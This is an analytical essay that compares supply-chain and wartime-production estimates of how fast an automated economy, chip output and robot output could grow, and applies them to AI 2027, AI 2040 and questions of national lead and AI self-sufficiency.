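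Forethought also expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Growth in wartime aircraft output instead slowed every year after 1941. A forecast that starts at the wartime rate and then accelerates therefore departs from the wartime record.

### Following the whole supply chain

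Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, tried to include the industries that the factory calculation leaves out by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelting, for example, might buy electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The latest full set for the United States covers about 400 industries in 2017.

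The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast American industry could mobilise again.

To find a growth rate, Binder divides each industry's output among three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

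Suppose there were only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output used up 50 cents of materials and energy, wore out 5 cents of equipment, and required 75 cents of buildings and machines. That leaves 45 cents for new buildings and machines. Capacity could grow at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60% a year, and would double in about 14 months. For 400 industries, Binder looks for the mix that can grow fastest while each industry supplies what the others need. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute that maximum growth rate.

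The economy grows slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. If companies could manufacture workers too, they could put far more of the output into expansion.

The table gives the growth rates from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* as doubling times in months. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

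| Assumption | Factories keep present hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 |
| Mining costs double | 16 | 12 |
| Equipment takes one month to install, buildings six | 18 | 14 |
| People consume roughly half the possible reinvestment | 36 | 26 |

The right-hand column uses a survey measure of how much factories could produce in an emergency, which Binder compares to wartime mobilisation. The estimate is therefore based on a wartime working pattern, but not on a wartime growth rate.

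Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot could do $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in about six weeks. Yet the economy takes more than a year to double at present hours, because the robots need steel, power and buildings. A robot's payback time is therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy around it grows. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, robot makers account for only 1.4% of output, and machinery makers for 17%. Even if robots and AI cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years.

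Results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour and less detailed tables, the doubling time is 1.0 year in France, 1.3 in the United States and 1.8 in Germany, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to American industry. Binder could not find reliable data for China, where robot makers would probably expand most.

Holding methods fixed at 2017 levels probably makes the estimated growth rate too low. American factories have been replacing workers with machinery for decades, so they now need more capital for each unit of output. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Choosing the best methods from several periods, and dropping offices and other things only human workers need, cuts the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months.

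Wartime factories used methods closer to those of 1947 than to today's, with less machinery and more workers. Their growth rates may therefore be too high for modern factories, unless cheap robots make it worthwhile to return to labour-intensive methods.

### The years before yearly doubling

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already concentrates on making machinery, metals and buildings. The American economy makes far more consumer goods and services, so it would have to shift first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long that shift would take. In its model, a planner directs investment wherever it speeds up growth most, while people keep consuming as much as they do today.

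Binder measures progress by energy output because every industry needs energy. The table gives the number of years from full automation until energy output reaches each level.

| | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories keep present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that new capital works immediately. With realistic construction delays, the 2.4 years becomes about four. The next doubling takes roughly half as long as the first because by then the economy makes much more of what it needs to expand.

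The transition resembles wartime conversion because both begin with an economy set up to make other goods. Machines that make other machines are scarce at first, as they were for the carmakers that took nearly two years to bring converted engine plants into full operation. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months, while electricity grows slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital.

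Unlike wartime officials, the planner never orders the wrong machines or fails to house the workers, and it starts with robots that can already do every job. It also invests more than 60% of GDP by the second year of the round-the-clock scenario and nearly 90% by the fourth, if consumption doesn't grow. American defence spending peaked at around 40% of GDP during the war. The two shares measure different things, but the comparison suggests that four years is a fast transition.

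A smaller investment share slows the transition, but even if people consumed 80% of output, energy output would double in under six years, assuming factories ran around the clock and construction had no delays.

Binder also let the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. This saved a few months at most, even when nothing was lost. Most existing capital either produces things people still need or consists of housing and other buildings that are little use for making machines. The result weakens Forethought's argument from reusing old capital if that argument is meant to cover the whole economy. It doesn't rule out Todd's idea of converting car plants, which could matter a great deal for robot output and very little for electricity.

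The transition model predicts much slower growth in the early years than a yearly doubling does. If energy output doubled every year from the first day of full automation, it would be 16 times its starting level after four years. Binder's model gives about twice the starting level once it includes construction delays.

The number of robots in the model grows much faster than the energy supply, from near zero to more than 20 million in use around the fourth year. Wartime aircraft production is a better comparison for robots than for energy, because aircraft manufacturing was also a small industry that drew on a much larger economy. Its growth rate is weak evidence of how quickly a country could double its electricity supply.

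### Assumptions about workers, technology and materials

The cost-based estimates describe a different situation from the wartime record.

| | Forethought | Binder's yearly doubling | American wartime aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | AI does the cognitive work and robots do the physical work | Robots and data centres replace all workers, at a cost | People, many of them new to factory work |
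| Technology | Current at first, then improving | 2017 methods | Designs and methods changed during the war |
| Building time | Added to the robot calculation | One month for equipment, six for buildings | Already part of the record |
| Raw materials | Not expected to limit growth | Mining costs double | Shortages already part of the record |

Binder notes that most factories take one to two years to build, but expects robot crews to finish in three to six months, with much of the capital idle for only part of that time. If buildings were instead delayed by two years and equipment by six months, the doubling time with factories running around the clock would be 18 months, before any increase in mining costs. Growth would then be slower than with Binder's building times, but still much faster than ordinary economic growth.

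Raw materials could have a larger effect. Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher metal costs barely change the result, and manufacturers can often replace copper with aluminium. Oil and gas are harder to replace. If the capital needed for all kinds of extraction rose tenfold, the doubling time would be about 26 months instead of 11. Binder estimates that building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust the world's oil.

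An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in about 17 months with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using costs projected for 2030. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed, so doubling with solar would probably take longer than 18 months. In Forethought's July 2026 interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder said that scarce materials are not a hard barrier. His figures support that view, but they are also consistent with growth at half the headline rate.

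### Objections to yearly doubling

The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth much more gradually. In their preliminary estimates, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They argue that tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that people still perform hold back the rest even after machines have taken over most of the work. They also warn that the weakest part of their results is the pace of automation, which they estimated with ChatGPT.

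Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before it needed more workers. But this would work only if most people could learn the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest ones, as fast as the economy grew. If one task in five remained, production could grow only fivefold.

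Most of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about how much AI will automate and when, which the input-output tables can't settle. Grilo (2026) made a similar point in the forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that the most advanced chip plants might be very hard to double every year, however much money companies spent. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that increasing the chip industry's production could make up for its long lead times. This answer holds if AI needs about as much computing power as Binder assumes. But the estimate Binder uses for the computing power needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, while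 the pessimistic case raises costs only tenfold. Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if AI needs 1,000 times as much computing power, but expects the problem to be temporary.

Binder also said that a chip shortage could be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries. Input-output tables generally have this limitation because they average together firms that make very different things. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 discussion between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, argued that tools and supply chains have always held manufacturers back more than design has. The transition model includes a shortage of machinery in general, but it can't represent a shortage of one machine that only a few firms know how to make.

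Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The best reply is that governments and companies would compete. Binder calculates that if two equal countries could each grow 80% a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years. In the July interview, Binder also argued that holding back is unstable when countries compete. American aircraft output stopped growing when the military needed fewer planes, and an automated economy could slow down after a similar demand shock if rivals reached an agreement or one of them won.

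### How independent the estimates are

Forethought and Binder both estimate about one year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were separate. Forethought credits the factory calculation to Constantin Arnscheidt and Binder, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. The methods also overlap, because dividing manufacturing capital by yearly output is close to an input-output calculation with a single industry. If official statistics understate the capital automated factories would need, both estimates will be too short.

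The robot calculation starts from different numbers, but it initially gives five months. It reaches a year only after Forethought adds the cost and building time of factories, using assumptions much like those behind the other methods.

The factory calculation left open the possibility that steel, power or construction would hold growth far below what it suggested. Binder's analysis of the whole supply chain, using input-output tables, makes that less likely, at least for an economy that has already reorganised itself around growth.

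The wartime record is more independent because it comes from different data and involves real factories. But it covers only planes, which were given priority and built by people, so its match with the projected yearly doubling of a whole automated economy is partly a coincidence. The match also depends on counting planes and starting in 1940, since other units and start years give different doubling times.

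The two kinds of estimate may be most useful for different periods. A small robot industry could grow at wartime rates or faster for a few years by drawing machines and materials from the rest of the economy. Denain and Rivière's historical cases imply 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth a year for humanoids after a demand shock. Once robots became a large part of the economy, their makers could no longer expand much faster than their suppliers. Binder's figures imply that growth would then be at most about 1.8-fold a year, assuming fixed methods, realistic building times and factories that run around the clock.

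## How the forecasts change under other readings of the history

If chipmakers matched wartime growth rates, their annual compute output could be 20 to 220 times as large after three years, depending on which wartime product they matched. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. In the rows that use a wartime rate, silicon output grows at that rate and chip efficiency also improves 1.35-fold each year, which is Dean's figure.

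The row with the lowest growth comes from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by someone who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip plants. The post estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and humanoid robots were available immediately, output of advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year, compared with 14% otherwise.

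| Reading | Yearly growth in compute made | Output after three years | Stock after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-plant estimate with AI and robots | 1.6 | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| Present trend | 2.5 | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| US military aircraft (2.0) | 2.7 | 20-fold | 19-fold |
| US fighters (2.8) | 3.8 | 54-fold | 44-fold |
| US tanks (4.47) | 6.0 | 220-fold | 158-fold |
| Present trend × 1.4 | 3.5 | 43-fold | 36-fold |
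| Present trend × 2.2 | 5.5 | 166-fold | 122-fold |
| Two years of present trend, then 5.5-fold | 2.5, then 5.5 | 34-fold | 27-fold |

The factors of 1.4 and 2.2 are the ends of the range that Denain and Rivière took from past demand shocks. The last column assumes that no chips wear out and that 60% of the starting stock is less than a year old.

The choice of wartime record affects the forecasts most. Using tank production instead of aircraft production as the model makes forecast output 11 times larger after three years. The starting date has the second-largest effect, since a two-year wait before the fastest acceleration cuts the result from 166-fold to 34-fold. Leaving out better chip designs would divide the figures in the wartime rows by about 2.5, and confusing output with stock would change them by at most 40%.

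The amount of electricity needed is a good reason to doubt the tank row. If chipmakers have sold 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, a 158-fold increase would bring the total to 8.2 billion by the end of 2029. Even if those chips needed only a fifth as much power as H100s for the same work, they would use more than three times the electricity that the United States now produces.

If the tank row is left out, the delay affects the forecast more than the choice between aircraft and fighters does. A delay seems likely because chipmakers need about two years to bring new plants into operation and their most advanced lines are already full. A demand shock would therefore have much less effect within three years than one would expect from its eventual growth rate.

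None of the wartime rows falls below the present trend, so a forecaster who looked only at them could miss a possible slowdown. The chip-plant estimate may be too low for AI chips, because they could still take capacity from phone chips, and it was made without assuming superintelligence. But it shows that a slowdown depends on how chip plants work and can't be ruled out with aircraft statistics.

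### Three years of robot production

In Denain and Rivière's projection, humanoid output would also be growing about 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2027. The robot figures therefore rise by similar factors, except that a count of robots leaves out improvements in each robot. Starting from 200,000 robots a year, the same readings give these results for the end of 2030.

| Reading | Humanoids a year |
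|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 1.6 million |
| Present trend, after the assumed slowdown | 3.2 million |
| US fighters | 4.4 million |
| Two years of trend, then the fastest acceleration | 7 million |
| US tanks | 18 million |
| Denain and Rivière's range | 9 to 34 million |

The row with the two-year delay falls inside the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible from factories and parts.

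*AI 2027* has factories making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after superintelligence arrives. Denain and Rivière's published range of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year is for three years after a demand shock. Their growth rates give 0.7 to 1.1 million a year one year after the shock, so the *AI 2027* figure is 11 to 17 times higher when both are taken at one year.

The two forecasts also assume different managers. At Denain and Rivière's growth rates, which assume human managers, production would take 2.4 to 3.2 years to reach 12 million humanoids a year. To reach that rate in one year, superintelligent managers would have to expand production 2.4 to 3.2 times faster, which is close to the threefold speed-up that Alexander used for bomber factories.

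The figure of a million a month in *AI 2027* includes vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoid robots, so the required speed-up depends on what share are humanoids.

| Humanoid share of the 12 million | Humanoids a year | Speed-up needed to get there in one year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 million | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| A quarter | 3 million | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| A tenth | 1.2 million | 1.0 to 1.4 |

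If only a tenth of the 12 million machines are humanoids, human managers working at Denain and Rivière's faster rate would nearly meet the humanoid target. Factories would still have to make the other 10.8 million machines, though many could be vehicles that car plants can already build.

A fair comparison of the two forecasts needs a measure of what the robots can do, such as the hours of human work they could replace. Counting every kind of robot doesn't work. By Denain and Rivière's count, the world made about 50 million robots in 2025, four times the yearly rate in *AI 2027*, but nearly all of them were vacuum cleaners and drones.

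### Software progress depends least on factories

A software-only intelligence explosion needs few new chips. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms and describes a software-driven takeoff lasting roughly a year.

At the present growth rate, the stock of compute rises 2.5-fold in that year. If the fastest acceleration began immediately, the stock would rise 4.3-fold. That would help, but the chip plants needed for that increase would probably open after the takeoff was over.

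Factory speed would matter more if AI researchers ran short of compute for their experiments. Sceptics expect such a shortage, which would stretch takeoff over decades as AI slowly automated the economy and built more chip plants. Alexander replies that most researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* thought AI help would speed up their work somewhat even without extra compute. That is fairly weak evidence for a one-year takeoff, because the argument depends on many small gains compounding.

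Developers can also increase training compute for a time without new chips. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI said the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. They put growth at 2.5- to 3-fold a year without the trend towards longer runs. They expected the overall pace to slow, but thought companies could sustain it for a couple of years by using whole clusters for training.

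Forecasts of when takeoff begins depend even less on wartime production figures. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The trends he found most persuasive were the length of coding tasks AI can complete and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

### When AI could do without human labour

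Robot production matters much more for self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain itself and keep growing in number if every human died. In their debate, Cotra puts the likely wait at about 10 years and Lee at about 50. Lee gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving.

Self-sufficiency depends on the stock of working robots. Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion robots. The table shows how many years it would take to build each stock if production starts at 200,000 humanoids a year and none wear out.

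| Yearly growth in output | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (US military aircraft) | 5.1 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| 2.5 (trend at the end of 2027) | 4.1 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 3.5 (slower acceleration) | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 5.5 (faster acceleration) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The figures for a billion robots are probably too optimistic. They extend surge rates well beyond three years, and Binder's supply-chain estimates imply much slower growth once robots are a large part of the economy.

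Replacing the aircraft rate with the fastest one saves at most six and a half years, while Cotra's and Lee's median dates are about 40 years apart. Growth in output therefore can't explain most of their disagreement. They disagree more about when production of good enough robots will begin, how long the robots will last and whether people will still have to do some of the work.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth and falling costs become very predictable once they start, but said it was much harder to predict when robots would become reliable and cheap to repair. He compared this with Waymo, whose software handled 99% of driving situations ten years ago but took unpredictably long to handle the rest.

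Lee imagined a robot that works for a week before its elbow motor fails. If factories made 12 million such robots a year and nobody repaired them, only about 230,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted five years, the same factories could keep 60 million working. A wartime growth rate helps to estimate how many robots factories could produce, but not how long the robots would last.

Starship's small delivery robots are another reason for Lee's caution. Lee visited them at George Mason University six years before the debate and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance and low profits held them back. If so, a working robot doesn't necessarily create a demand shock like the wartime one forecasters use.

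Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site for tasks its machines couldn't do. He thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people even if AI made all the high-level decisions. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

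Chip plants are a hard case for both Lee and Cotra. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of the staff's knowledge isn't written down. Cotra replied that AI companies have a strong financial reason to train AI to do those jobs, since TSMC can't meet their demand for chips, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by experiment. Cotra also thinks AI might do without conventional robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, in which case aircraft and tank production figures would be of little use.

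Production speed affects the forecast date more under Kokotajlo's assumptions than under Lee's. If superintelligence can quickly design a durable robot with good hands, as Kokotajlo assumes, most of the remaining delay is the time it takes to build enough of them. Lee would expect a long wait even if factories could be built instantly.

### Compute growth under a negotiated slowdown

Production speed is central to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, AI would improve mainly through more compute, while governments slowed the search for better algorithms. Inspectors can find and monitor large data centres, but a secret project could copy a better algorithm.

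In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research. If 52 million have been sold by the end of 2026, the stock would need to double each year for two years to reach that figure. If it grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would reach 325 million, so this part of the scenario needs no wartime surge.

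Growth later becomes much faster. Robots build power plants, chip plants and data centres, which supply the compute to run more AI workers. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year, and countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits for it.

In the scenario, citizens also receive a dividend tied to compute production. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If the dividend grew only because compute production did, production would have to rise eightfold a year, faster than any growth rate in the compute table. But governments could pay out a growing share of income from AI, so production may grow more slowly than that.

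One reader doubted that the physical build-out could happen so quickly, because it seemed to require several years without serious shortages of electricity, memory, packaging or chip plants, and robots reliable enough to build and run all of these. The reader also thought the argument was circular, since it relies on robots to make compute grow quickly and on more compute to help produce better robots.

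The AI Futures Project replied that these bottlenecks already slow compute growth, but not enough to prevent the growth in the scenario. It added that AI companies close to automating their own research would probably also be close to having robots that can build power plants and chip plants.

The first part of the answer is reasonable for the years before 2029, when the scenario assumes slower growth than chipmakers have recently achieved. The second part is less convincing, because better AI research could improve robots' software but doesn't shorten the wait for a clean room or make a robot's hands last longer. Another reader, with experience of industrial sites, thought permits, materials and transport would mean new factories took years to get running, even in an extremely aggressive case.

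Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but long delays before it affects GDP. They call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

Whether making a million robots a month would produce double-digit growth depends on how useful the robots are and how far the price of their work falls. On Binder's assumptions about cost and earnings, a year's output of 12 million robots would cost $360 billion, about 1% of American GDP, and do about $3.1 trillion of work a year, nearly 10% of GDP.

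Kokotajlo warned Rodriguez that if the agreement failed, a renewed race could begin with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before, and would therefore go faster. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise tenfold in two and a half years and 100-fold in five. If it only doubled each year, the same increases would take 3.3 and 6.6 years. Because of this risk, the plan puts new data centres where the rival country could destroy them if the deal collapsed.

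### How large a national lead could become

When two countries start with equal output, the faster one's advantage after a number of years is:

lead = (faster annual multiple ÷ slower annual multiple)^years

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. The American economy would be about twice as large after three years and about nine times as large after ten, so the military danger depends on how long the difference in growth rates lasts as well as on its size.

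Wartime production shows how quickly relative output can change. Britain, which had begun its build-up earlier, made two and a half times as many military aircraft as the United States in 1940 but less than a third as many in 1943.

A head start produces a larger lead in output when growth is faster. If two countries follow the same path a year apart, the leader has twice the other's output at the average American aircraft rate and 5.5 times as much at the fastest acceleration. A country with a fifth of its rival's output would need 2.3 years to reach the rival's present level at the aircraft rate, but only 11 months at the fastest acceleration.

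One country may also lead in robots while another leads in chips. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another scenario, China is five times ahead in robots and energy in 2028–2030 but five times behind in compute. A fast build-out would favor China if robots and electricity were the main limits on growth, and the United States if chips were. In *AI 2040*, robots are used to expand chip production, so China's lead in robots could eventually help it catch up in compute, but only as quickly as those robots could build and run chip plants.
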